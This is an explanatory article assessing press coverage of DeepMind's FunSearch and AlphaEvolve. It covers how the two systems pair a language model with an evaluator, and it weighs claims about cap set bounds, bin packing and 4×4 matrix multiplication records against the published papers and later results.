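# Will Douglas Heaven's reporting on FunSearch and AlphaEvolve as mathematical discovery by AI

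## Heaven's articles and how the two systems work

Will Douglas Heaven is the senior editor for AI at *MIT Technology Review*. According to his profile there, he covers new research, emerging trends and the people behind them, and has a doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London. Between December 2023 and June 2025, he wrote three articles that discussed FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, two systems that Google DeepMind built to search for new results in mathematics and computing. Both systems pair a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text or code to continue the text it receives, with an evaluator, a program that runs and scores each piece of code the model writes.

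### Three articles in eighteen months

Heaven's article "Google DeepMind used a large language model to solve an unsolved math problem" came out on 14 December 2023, the day *Nature* published the FunSearch paper. He reported that the company had used an LLM to "crack a famous unsolved problem in pure mathematics", which the article's first headline called "unsolvable". The cap set problem is to find the most points one can pick from an n-dimensional grid, where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, so that no three lie on a line. A line that leaves the grid on one side comes back in on the other. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a larger set than anyone had found before.

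Heaven was mostly interested in the tool. LLMs had a reputation for making things up, but this one had helped to produce a fact. "It's not in the training data -- it wasn't even known," Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research at DeepMind and a coauthor of the paper, told him, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Uses LLM To Solve Unsolvable Math Problem*. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, likewise argue that if a result beats the best one known, the model cannot simply have retrieved it from its training data. Heaven also sought an outside opinion from Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who thought the approach promising. Tao had once described the cap set problem as perhaps his favourite open question. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*,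 the white paper on the later system, credit Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano with suggesting most of the open problems on which the system made its mathematical discoveries.

The article of 14 May 2025 had a broader headline, "Google DeepMind's new AI agent cracks real-world problems better than humans can". Heaven reported that AlphaEvolve had improved on existing solutions to problems in mathematics and to practical problems inside Google, such as allocating jobs to machines in its data centres. Jakob Moosbauer, a mathematician at the University of Warwick, told him that the system could take on many kinds of problem because it searches for algorithms that produce solutions, while other methods search for the solutions directly. Manuel Kauers of Johannes Kepler University Linz expected the gains in matrix multiplication to have practical uses. Novikov and colleagues attribute four of the earlier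 records that AlphaEvolve beat to papers that Kauers and Moosbauer wrote together, so both had good reason to look for a flaw.

Heaven's third piece, *What's next for AI and math* (MIT Technology Review, 4 June 2025), surveys the field. He starts with expMath, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA hopes to develop an "AI coauthor" for mathematicians, and asks how far AI is from that. Emily de Oliveira Santos of the University of São Paulo had seen GPT-4 go wrong within a few lines on a topology problem that OpenAI's later model o1 solved. But she warned that problems from the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, often depend on clever tricks, whereas research is more exploratory and has many more components. Martin Bridson of Oxford was unsurprised that machines did well at the Olympiad, since training camps teach teenagers to do the same. Bridson, who is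 also president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of its Millennium Prize Problems, judged AI "very far away" from saying anything serious about those problems.

Sergei Gukov of the California Institute of Technology described nearly all of mathematics as path-finding. A school problem takes perhaps 10 to 40 steps, while a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take perhaps a million lines. His group had built a system that bundles many steps into one "supermove", and used it to rule out a 40-year-old proposed counterexample to the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, an open question in algebra. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney, who had worked with Meta on a tool for generating interesting examples, thought that AI could contribute to research but saw no flood of new theorems. Heaven credited AlphaEvolve with better results than any human's on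 "more than 50 unsolved mathematics puzzles", well above the number in the white paper. He closed by predicting that the true breakthroughs would still come from people.

### From games to programs

In the FunSearch article Heaven traced a line of earlier DeepMind systems that had treated mathematical problems as games. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, presented AlphaTensor, which looks for quick ways of multiplying matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. One can write the rule for multiplying two n × n matrices as a three-dimensional table T of zeros and ones. On each move the player picks three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and subtracts from T the table u ⊗ v ⊗ w, whose entries are the products of one number from each list. The aim is to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible. A player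 who gets there in R moves has shown that

T = u₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ w₁ + u₂ ⊗ v₂ ⊗ w₂ + … + u_R ⊗ v_R ⊗ w_R

and each term on the right costs one scalar multiplication, that is, one multiplication of two numbers. A shorter game is therefore a cheaper method. AlphaTensor learned to play with the machinery of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, in which a neural network picks out promising moves and a search looks ahead along them.

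AlphaDev did something similar for sorting. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which each move adds one processor instruction to a program. The reward depends on whether the program sorts its test sequences correctly and how fast it is. AlphaDev found a routine that sorts three items in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human routine. Its routines for three, four and five items went into a standard library for the programming language C++.

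Someone had to design the moves and reward for each of these games. Bernardino Romera-Paredes, who worked on AlphaTensor and then on FunSearch, told Heaven that AlphaTensor was great at matrix multiplication but basically nothing else. An LLM that writes code does not need new moves for each problem. The same model can attempt any problem for which one program can generate candidate answers and another can score them, which is why Heaven thought language models widened the range of problems AI could attempt.

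### How FunSearch searches

People first write the evaluator and a skeleton, the fixed part of the program around the piece that the LLM will rewrite. For cap sets, the skeleton is a greedy procedure that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line with two points already chosen. The evaluator measures the size of the resulting set. Because the rest of the program is fixed, that size depends only on the priority function, a short piece of code that takes a point and returns a number.

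The search starts from a priority function that gives every point the same value. If ties go to whichever point comes first in numerical order, the procedure collects exactly the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. There are 2ⁿ of those in n dimensions, so in eight dimensions the search starts with a set of 256 points and has to find a larger one.

In each round, the system takes two earlier priority functions from a database and pastes them into a prompt, the lower-scoring one as `priority_v0` and the higher-scoring one as `priority_v1`. Below them it adds the header of a function `priority_v2` with an empty body. Because an LLM continues text, this arrangement encourages it to write the next version in an improving series. An evaluator then runs the skeleton with the new function. If the code exceeds its time or memory limit or produces an invalid set, the system discards the function.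 Otherwise, the function enters the database with its score and can appear in a later prompt. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two examples worked better than one and that more than two added little.

Choosing which programs to show the model is the delicate part. If the database served up nothing but the current champions, the search would soon be circling around a single idea. FunSearch therefore splits the population into separate "islands". Each prompt draws on one island, and whatever the model writes goes back to the same island. Every four hours the system empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each of them with the best program from a randomly chosen survivor. Inside an island it groups programs that have identical scores on all the test inputs, and it picks group i with probability

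P(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

where s(i) is the group's score, the sum runs over all groups j, and T (here a "temperature", nothing to do with the table above) sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. A high temperature makes the choice nearly even and a low one concentrates it on the leaders. The temperature falls as the island fills up, then jumps back and falls again. Within a group, shorter programs have better odds.

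The preference for short code matters because many of the objects mathematicians want have a lot of structure. One of the sets in the FunSearch paper contains more than 200,000 vectors, but a program of a few lines generates it.

The LLM had no special training for this. The team used Codey, a Google model for writing code, and preferred speed to quality. They drew about a million samples from it, typically with 15 samplers (processes that query the model) feeding 150 evaluators on ordinary processors. They regard the model only as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". These programs generally improve only slightly on the ones already in the database, but selection turns the small gains into a large one. Heaven's wording, that DeepMind *used* a language model to crack the problem, fits this well enough, because the model on its own would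 have had no reliable way to tell a good priority function from a bad one.

### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve keeps the loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on its mathematical uses, boils it down to a generator that mutates the better programs and an evaluator that the user typically provides. What changed is how much code the model may rewrite and how much it gets to read. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems point by point:

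| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| LLM samples | millions | thousands suffice |
| Time to score a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Contents of the prompt | earlier solutions only | rich context and feedback |
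| Effect of a stronger LLM | none | better results |
| Scores to optimise | one | several at once |

The user marks which blocks of code the model may change, and the rest serves as the skeleton. The model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement. Besides earlier programs and their scores, the prompt can contain instructions, equations or whole research papers. The LLM can also write part of the prompt, which then evolves alongside the programs. In 2025 the system used two of Google's Gemini models, the faster Flash to generate many ideas and the stronger Pro to add an occasional better one. Because there were so few samples to score, the team could use around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, and a series of increasingly hard tests eliminated weak candidates early.

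A FunSearch program builds its cap set from nothing, whereas on many mathematical problems AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for improvements. Each program receives the best construction so far (the explicit object, such as a set of points, that achieves the score) and a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs make big gains from a random or simple start, and later ones fine-tune the result. This goes further in the direction Moosbauer had praised, but it probably has a drawback. A priority function describes the set it builds, but a program that improves an existing construction need not describe the result. Novikov and colleagues suspect that the older approach still suits highly symmetric objects better, because the code that builds them is short.

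To see which changes mattered, the AlphaEvolve team switched off parts of the system one at a time. On matrix multiplication, the full version beat versions without evolution, added context, self-written prompts, whole-file edits or the stronger LLM. On a second problem, about how many spheres can touch a central one, they tested only the versions without evolution and without context, and both did worse than the full system. They ran each setting only three times. Still, the result without evolution is informative, because that version amounts to repeatedly asking the same LLM to improve the same starting program.

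Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* pointed out that DeepMind had not released AlphaEvolve to outside researchers when it announced the system. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), who work on AlphaEvolve at Google, write that the company made it generally available in July 2026.

### What the evaluator can settle

Heaven's June article contains one mistake about the mechanism. He wrote that after the LLM has written its code, "a second model" evaluates the solutions and picks the best, but the evaluator is normally a Python function that the user writes. For mathematical problems, this function is usually very simple. It runs the evolved code, checks that the object has the required property, and returns the object's size. Users can also add an LLM to grade qualities such as simplicity. LLMs make things up, so if a second LLM did the judging, its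 errors could pass straight into the results. When ordinary code checks the object, a reader has grounds to accept a record without trusting any language model.

The same check limits what the systems can do. Romera-Paredes and colleagues list what FunSearch needs to work well: a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a part of the program that people can isolate for the model to rewrite. Finding proofs fell outside its scope because nobody had a clear way to score a partly correct proof. They contrast this with MAX-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible and the score is the number satisfied. AlphaEvolve depends less on isolating a small part of the code, but Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automatic evaluator as its main limitation, one that rules out many experiments in the natural sciences.

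Building the evaluator also takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and learning which scoring would steer the system towards valid solutions. Under DeepMind's division of labour, people define the "what" and AlphaEvolve works out the "how", which leaves people with much of the research.

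The final score shows that a certain construction exists and how good it is, but Heaven claimed more than that. He called the cap set problem solved, though finding a bigger set does not rule out one that is bigger still. He called AlphaEvolve's results new and better than anything people had come up with, but evaluators don't check what people had come up with. He also treated the results as advances in mathematics. Mathematicians generally want to understand why an answer is true, and a program can score very well without anybody understanding it.

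## What "solved" meant for FunSearch and the cap set problem

The headline of Heaven's FunSearch article originally described the cap set problem as "unsolvable". It now uses "unsolved", but the original word remains where people copied it early. Willison (2023) repeats "unsolvable" in *16th December 2023*, a blog post from two days after the article, and writes that DeepMind had found a solution.

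"Unsolvable" was wrong, because in any given dimension there are only finitely many sets of points, so a computer could in principle check them all. *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024), a sceptical review of FunSearch by a computer scientist at New York University, estimates that the program would need about 40 lines of code. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the size of the search space in eight dimensions at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, far too large for any computer to work through.

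"Solved" takes longer to judge, because several questions go by the name of the cap set problem.

### Exact answers and bounds

Mathematicians study c(n), the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions. They can ask for its exact value in a particular dimension, but they are more interested in how fast it grows as n increases. It grows roughly like Cⁿ for some number C, called the capacity, whose exact value is unknown. Without an exact answer to either question, they can still prove a lower bound (the true value is at least this) or an upper bound (it is at most this). FunSearch produced new lower bounds for c(8) and C but did not find the exact value of either.

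The two-dimensional case, a grid of nine points, shows the difference between these tasks. Suppose FunSearch's greedy procedure gives every point the same priority and considers them in numerical order. It takes (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2) because that would complete a line, and takes (1,0) and (1,1). Each remaining point would complete a line, so it stops with four. This set proves that c(2) is at least 4.

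To prove that c(2) is exactly 4, one has to rule out every set of five. Suppose a set of five had no three points in a line. Each of the grid's three rows would hold at most two of its points, so the rows would hold two, two and one. Call the lone point P. Apart from its own row, three lines pass through P, and together they cover the other two rows. The other four points lie on these three lines, so two of them share a line with P, which contradicts the assumption. Running the greedy procedure, however many times, would not have supplied this argument.

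*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), a philosophical analysis, puts the same point in logical terms. The statement that c(8) exceeds 496 says that a certain kind of set exists, so one example proves it. FunSearch's evaluator measures examples, and no single example can prove an upper bound, which is a statement about all sets.

Mathematicians know the exact size of the largest cap set in each dimension up to six: 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112. The eight-dimensional grid can be cut into nine parallel six-dimensional slices, each holding at most 112 points of a cap set, so c(8) is at most 1,008. The exact value of c(8) is still unknown, and FunSearch did not lower this crude upper bound.

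### A set of 512 points and a bound of 2.2202

In eight dimensions, the constant priority that did well on the small grid gives only 256 points. The record before FunSearch was 496, and FunSearch reached 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that only four of their 140 runs reached that size. That rate of one in 35 fits the "few dozen repetitions of the overall process" that Willison quotes. One successful run would have been enough, because anyone can check the finished set.

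The new set does not improve the lower bound on the capacity C. If A and B are cap sets, then joining each point of A to each point of B, coordinates end to end, gives another cap set. Repeating this with copies of one cap set of size s in n dimensions shows that C ≥ s^(1/n). The 512-point set in eight dimensions gives a bound of about 2.181, which is weaker than the bound of about 2.196 from the optimal 112-point set in six dimensions, known for decades.

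The progress on C came from a separate search for admissible sets, which are collections of vectors of length n with entries 0, 1 and 2. The vectors serve as instructions for assembling small cap sets into very large ones. Each vector has the same number w of non-zero entries, and no two have them in exactly the same positions. Any three vectors must also have some coordinate where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2 in some order. This condition prevents points built from three different instructions from lining up. For a given n and w, a larger admissible set gives a better bound on C.

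Tyrrell (2023) had used this approach in *New lower bounds for cap sets* to reach C ≥ 2.2180. FunSearch found a complete admissible set with n = 12 and w = 7, which raised the bound to 2.2184. People then noticed a symmetry in the program's output and restricted the search to symmetric sets. That led to a complete set of 3,003 vectors with n = 15, then to an incomplete set of 237,984 vectors with n = 24, which gives C ≥ 2.2202.

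The best upper bound was, and still is, about 2.756. FunSearch reduced the gap between the bounds, which had been 0.538, by 0.0022, or about 0.4%. Romera-Paredes and colleagues correctly call this the largest improvement to the lower bound in 20 years, but they also say that the new bound is still far from the upper one. *The cap set constant*, an online table of bounds, lists only one other improvement between 2004 and FunSearch, Tyrrell's, which raised the lower bound by 0.0007.

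The word "solved" may come partly from the vocabulary of computer search, where a "solution" is any candidate that satisfies the rules and a better solution replaces a worse one. FunSearch did find a solution in that sense. The paper is mostly careful, and its abstract claims "new constructions of large cap sets", but a passage on related work also uses the phrase "solving open hard problems". A reader of Heaven's article would nevertheless expect that mathematicians could now stop working on the problem. Davis's list of earlier achievements includes a case where they could, the Robbins conjecture in algebra, which an automated theorem prover proved in 1996.

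### The records in late 2026

Later work has raised the lower bound above 2.2202. Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, used another system that combines an LLM with evolutionary search. The system matched FunSearch's admissible sets and then found one with 1,270,863 vectors, which raised the bound to 2.2203. Eric Naslund announced 2.22175 in September 2026. Two months later, Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, proved that C is greater than 2.2292.

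| Year | Lower bound on C | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2.2101 | |
| 2004 | 2.2173 | 0.0072 |
| 2023 (Tyrrell) | 2.2180 | 0.0007 |
| 2023 (FunSearch) | 2.2202 | 0.0022 |
| 2025 | 2.2203 | 0.0001 |
| September 2026 | 2.22175 | 0.0015 |
| November 2026 | 2.2292 | 0.0075 |

Lu's gain over Naslund is more than three times the size of FunSearch's over Tyrrell, and it came from a change of method. Earlier constructions required every building block to be free of lines. Lu allows seven-dimensional blocks that contain lines, but arranges them in long coded patterns so that the assembled set has none. Lu makes these blocks by deleting one coordinate from the 512 points of FunSearch's eight-dimensional set. FunSearch's capacity record has therefore been beaten, but its eight-dimensional set has turned out to be useful for the capacity after all. The lower bound has still risen by only about 2% of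 the gap between the two bounds before FunSearch.

*Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* (Holden, 2026) still lists 512 as the best known size in eight dimensions as of November 2026. In nine dimensions, FunSearch had only equalled the old record of 1,082, which Holden raised to 1,104 with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Holden's method can also be used to build FunSearch's set by hand. It starts from a cap set that stays the same when the signs of two chosen coordinates are flipped (counting 2 as −1), and replaces those two coordinates with four. If the original set has s points, c of which have zeros in both chosen coordinates, the new set has 4(s + c) points. The classical 112-point set in six dimensions has c = 16, which gives 4 × 128 = 512. A computer check over all 6,561 points of the grid confirmed that the result is FunSearch's set in different coordinates. People therefore had what they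 needed to reach a record of 512 long before 2023, but apparently nobody had put it together.

In June 2026, Hametner and Tyrrell proved in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* that for any cap set, there is another in a higher dimension that gives a strictly better lower bound on C when multiplied by itself. So no single finite cap set gives the exact capacity in this way. A program that outputs one set at a time can keep raising the lower bound forever without solving the problem in the sense of reaching C.

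### Davis's review

Davis wrote his review within a month of the *Nature* paper. He quotes Heaven's opening paragraphs as an example of the technology press happily joining in DeepMind's celebration. He finds the mathematics only moderately interesting, though he warns that he is no expert in it. His complaints are about how famous the problem is, how narrow the method is, and what part the LLM played.

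In discussing the problem's fame, Davis addresses a remark by Terence Tao that many articles repeated. Davis thinks Tao mainly wanted to know whether cap sets can fill a fixed share of the grid however many dimensions it has. He says Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that they cannot, by showing that C is at most 2.756. Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, later became a coauthor of the FunSearch paper.

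Davis has the history slightly wrong. The editorial introduction to Tyrrell's paper describes Roy Meshulam's proof in the 1990s that a cap set has at most about 3ⁿ/n points. That is roughly 1/n of all the points, a share that shrinks towards zero, so the question as Davis puts it already had an answer when Tao wrote his post in 2007. Ellenberg and Gijswijt did settle whether C is below 3, which was still open then. Tao's title, "Open question: best bounds for cap sets", is broader than either question because it also covers better lower bounds.

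Davis's point still holds after the correction. Some mathematicians use "the cap set problem" to mean the question of whether C equals 3. In that sense, people had solved it years before FunSearch, and one of them was on the FunSearch team.

Davis suggests that the conditions under which the paper says FunSearch "works best" may be the conditions under which it works at all. He also asks which other problems the team tried, since the paper doesn't list failures. The supplement offers some evidence of range. On the "corners" problem, a relative of the cap set problem about avoiding L-shaped triples of points, Romera-Paredes and colleagues raised two lower bounds on the capacity, from 3.391 to 3.421 and from 7 to 7.280. On an information theory problem about how many messages one can send without any risk of confusion, they improved one record from 748 to 754 and matched several others. However,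 all of these problems ask for the largest possible set under some rule, so the results support Davis's concern about narrowness as much as they counter it.

Davis was also surprised that the team had used such a simple skeleton, in which a point's priority doesn't depend on which points are already in the set. He thought a more sophisticated search might do better, but the team had tried letting the programs use the current state of the set in more elaborate ways and reported no improvement.

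### What the language model contributed

Davis claims that the model was never told what problem it was working on. It was repeatedly given two priority functions and wrote a third. He observes that if an AI with superhuman mathematical ability took the model's place, it would have no chance to use that ability, because nobody would have mentioned cap sets to it.

The published code suggests that this is too strong. The cap set program in the supplement begins with the comment "Finds large cap sets", and the function that the model rewrites has a description saying that it ranks points for adding to the cap set. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, the system removes the earlier functions from the program when it builds a prompt but otherwise keeps the program's structure, so the model probably did see the name of the problem. It did not see the greedy procedure or the evaluator, and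 Romera-Paredes and colleagues judge that it "does not use much context about the problem". They and Davis disagree less about the model's role than the tone of his review implies.

A better test of the model's importance is to remove it, as the team did for the admissible set with 3,003 vectors, a different task from the search for the 512 points. They replaced the LLM with hand-written random changes, such as inserting an arithmetic operation or swapping one variable for another, and left the rest of FunSearch unchanged.

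Davis obtained exact figures for FunSearch's best run from Pawan Kumar, a co-author of the paper. The run started 1,161 vectors short of the full set. It was 468 short after 840 calls to the LLM, 75 short after 88,548 calls, and had the full set after 1,732,100. The version with random changes needed more than a million programs to get within 800 vectors of the full set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran it past 50 million programs, and it levelled off without getting closer than 240.

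The LLM made the search far faster, especially at the start, and took it further. It also saved people work, since the team had tuned the random changes while looking at FunSearch's best programs and still kept finding operations they had to add by hand. But the random version did better than they had expected, which they credit to the skeleton and the evolutionary search. When they kept the LLM and removed either of those, no run found the full set. The complete system found it in only two of five runs.

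StarCoder, a smaller open model for writing code, never found the full set in five runs, but still beat the previous bound on C. If FunSearch's success had depended on the model's mathematical insight, one would expect the choice of model to matter more. Both models can write plausible code, and this seems to have been enough. Davis concludes that we can learn nothing about an LLM's knowledge of mathematics from FunSearch's success. That conclusion is compatible with the LLM having been essential, and also with Heaven's remark, which Davis quotes, that such models can make discoveries if one throws out most of what they produce.

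There is also a case for FunSearch over conventional software. The team ran 1,024 copies of a leading solver for logic problems in parallel, for at least 50 hours each, to look for complete admissible sets. With restrictions that Tyrrell had worked out by hand, the solver succeeded at n = 11 but failed at n = 12, where FunSearch succeeded without those restrictions. The team estimated that an experiment with two million samples from StarCoder cost a modest $800 to $1,400. Tao's favourable comments to Heaven were about the approach, and this evidence supports it more strongly than Davis's verdict of "niche" allows.

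### Bin packing and the word "faster"

Heaven also reported that FunSearch had found a "faster" method for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few containers as possible. In the version the team studied, items arrive one at a time, and the program must place each before seeing the next. Two simple, standard rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the bin that will have the least space left over.

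Romera-Paredes and colleagues did not compare how quickly the methods run. They counted bins. Their measure is the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, one that a program usually cannot reach without seeing all the items in advance. They tested on four standard collections of problems (OR1 to OR4) and on items drawn from a Weibull distribution, a statistical pattern that resembles many real scheduling jobs:

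| Excess bins | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

If the theoretical minimum were 10,000 bins, best fit would use 379 extra bins on the last row and FunSearch would use three. The result was also far more repeatable than the 512-point cap set. All ten separate runs on the Weibull problems beat both standard rules, with an average excess of 0.44% at 10,000 items.

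The best program for the OR collections gives a bin a score of 4 if the item would leave at most 2 units of space, and lower scores as the leftover space grows. The score reaches its minimum of 0.9 when between 7 and 9 units would remain, then rises to 0.99 for bins with plenty of room. The program therefore places an item where it fits very tightly if such a bin is available, and otherwise favors bins where the remaining gap is large enough for another item, whereas best fit tends to leave small gaps that no later item will fill.

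These are good results against a modest standard. FunSearch evolved separate programs for the two kinds of data and trained each on the kind of problem it would later face, while first fit and best fit are general rules that nobody had tuned to either. The paper cites earlier work in which evolved rules with a memory of past items also beat best fit, but it does not compare FunSearch with them. Davis could not establish whether first fit and best fit were still the best methods available. The paper would have supported Heaven if he had written that FunSearch's method wastes fewer bins than the two usual rules.

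## What "better than humans" meant for AlphaEvolve

In both of his 2025 articles, Heaven wrote that AlphaEvolve had outdone people. That could mean that nobody had published the result before, that it beats the best published result, or that it is useful. A result can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

### Counting the successes

The AlphaEvolve team tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. Novikov and colleagues report that it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%, which leaves about 5% where it fell short. Heaven gave the 75% and 20% correctly in May. In June, however, he wrote in MIT Technology Review that it had outdone humans on more than 50 puzzles, which was the number of problems attempted. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, counts improvements on 13 problems, so the June figure was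 about four times too high.

Some of those improvements are tiny. One problem, posed by Paul Erdős, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two halves so that no single difference between members of the two halves occurs too often. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known upper bound on a constant in this problem from 0.380926 to 0.380924. On a problem about packing regular hexagons into a larger one, it cut the smallest known side of the outer hexagon from 4.000 to 3.942, or about 1.5%.

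The ties are harder to interpret. No system can beat a construction that is already the best possible, and Novikov and colleagues think this is likely the situation in many of the problems where AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction. Readers could not judge for themselves, because the team published only the problems with an improvement, "to avoid clutter". Davis calls this a lame justification. He asked, for instance, whether the team had tried the kissing problem (how many spheres can touch a central one) only in 11 dimensions, where it reported a record, and how much human time, computing and failed experimentation had gone into each result.

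AlphaEvolve impressed Davis more than FunSearch had. DeepMind had applied FunSearch to only four problems when it announced the system, and AlphaTensor had never gone beyond matrix multiplication, so he had reason to wonder whether these methods would work elsewhere. The breadth of AlphaEvolve's results convinced him that they would. He also found it remarkable that AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples from the language model, while FunSearch had needed millions. He doubted that AlphaEvolve had ever written anything but Python, but he overlooked the part of the white paper that describes a change to a chip design in the hardware language Verilog.

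### From 64 multiplications to 48

Each of the 16 entries in the product of two 4 × 4 matrices is a sum of four products, so the school method takes 64 scalar multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Two of his seven products are

P = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and Q = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top right entry of the answer. That entry alone takes two multiplications either way, but P and Q each appear in another entry too, which saves the eighth multiplication. To multiply 4 × 4 matrices, one cuts each into four 2 × 2 blocks and treats the blocks as numbers. Strassen's method then needs seven block products of seven multiplications each, for a total of 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48.

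Saving one multiplication in 49 is a small gain, but it compounds when the method is applied repeatedly to larger matrices. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns can be divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks five times over, so the two methods need 49⁵ (about 282 million) and 48⁵ (about 255 million) multiplications, a saving of nearly 10%. A 4 × 4 method with r multiplications uses about n to the power log₄ r multiplications for n × n matrices. This exponent is 2.807 for 49 and 2.792 for 48.

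Theorists had much lower exponents by other routes. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, give 2.371339 as the best then known, and note that many such methods are advantageous only for astronomically large matrices. A 4 × 4 method would have to use at most 26 multiplications to beat that exponent. AlphaEvolve's 48 was therefore a record for 4 × 4 matrices, but not for matrix multiplication in general.

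Even for 4 × 4 matrices, nobody has shown that 48 multiplications is the minimum. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still listed finding a method with 47 as an unsolved problem, and described 48 as unlikely to be the minimum.

AlphaTensor had reached 47 multiplications in 2022, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Terms can cancel there that would not cancel in ordinary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve's method needs one more multiplication but works for ordinary real and complex numbers, so it improves on AlphaTensor's by being more general.

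AlphaEvolve found the 48 products indirectly, by improving a standard program that adjusts coefficients little by little until the products add up to the right answer. Over 15 successive changes, it added random noise, a penalty for coefficients that are not whole or half numbers, and a step that occasionally replaces values at random. The evaluator rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number before checking the result, so the finished method is exact.

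AlphaEvolve set records for 14 matrix sizes. But people had also used computers to set earlier records. Four came from a numerical solver, and Kauers and Moosbauer found theirs by computer search. Heaven reported in May that Kauers and a colleague had just found some of the same speedups with another technique. In those cases, AlphaEvolve still beat the record in the white paper's table, but the other technique could beat it too.

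### Had anyone reached 48 before?

If all one wants is to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers, 48 multiplications have been enough since 1968. Shmuel Winograd noticed that

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The product a₁a₂ depends only on the row of the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on the column of the second, so each can be computed once and reused. Each of the 16 entries then needs two new products, which makes 32, and the reusable ones add 16, for a total of 48. However, the trick assumes that a₁b₁ equals b₁a₁, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices. One therefore cannot apply it recursively to the blocks of a larger matrix, which would compound the saving. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed, and exclude them for this reason.

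A more awkward precedent is the 2024 paper *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, in which Igor Kaporin, of the Russian Academy of Sciences, reported a method with 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices that does work on blocks. The Brent equations are the conditions under which a list of products adds up to matrix multiplication. For 48 products in the 4 × 4 case, the system has 4,096 equations in 2,304 unknown coefficients. Kaporin shrank it several times over and solved it numerically. He also found a method with 32 multiplications for a 2 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 5 matrix. The AlphaEvolve white paper gives the earlier records for these two sizes as 49 and 33, and counts both among its 14 improvements.

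It is not certain that Kaporin's method is exact. He describes his check as exact "up to the floating point tolerance", meaning the equations balance to within a computer's rounding error. Such a check alone strongly suggests an exact solution but doesn't prove one. Moran and colleagues treat the method as genuine, while Epoch AI credits AlphaEvolve with the first 48. Kaporin seems to have reached 48 first, and AlphaEvolve's team may have been the first to publish an exact version.

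AlphaEvolve's method is nevertheless new. Mathematicians regard two methods as equivalent if a change of coordinates turns one into the other. Given invertible matrices X, Y and Z, one can multiply XAY⁻¹ by YBZ⁻¹ instead of A by B, and recover AB from the result because Y⁻¹ and Y cancel. This changes the method's coefficients but not the number of multiplications.

Moran and colleagues worked out when such a change can remove complex numbers, those that involve i, the square root of −1. Each of the 48 products comes with three matrices of coefficients. Multiplied together, these give a matrix M, which the change of coordinates turns into XMX⁻¹. If the result is to be real for all 48 products, there must be a single matrix S such that

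SM = M̄S for every M, and SS̄ = I

where the bar reverses the sign of every i and I is the identity matrix. A computer can search for S by solving linear equations. Moran and colleagues found that no suitable S exists for Kaporin's method, so it has no equivalent in real numbers. AlphaEvolve's method does have one, so the two cannot be equivalent.

### Complex numbers and practical use

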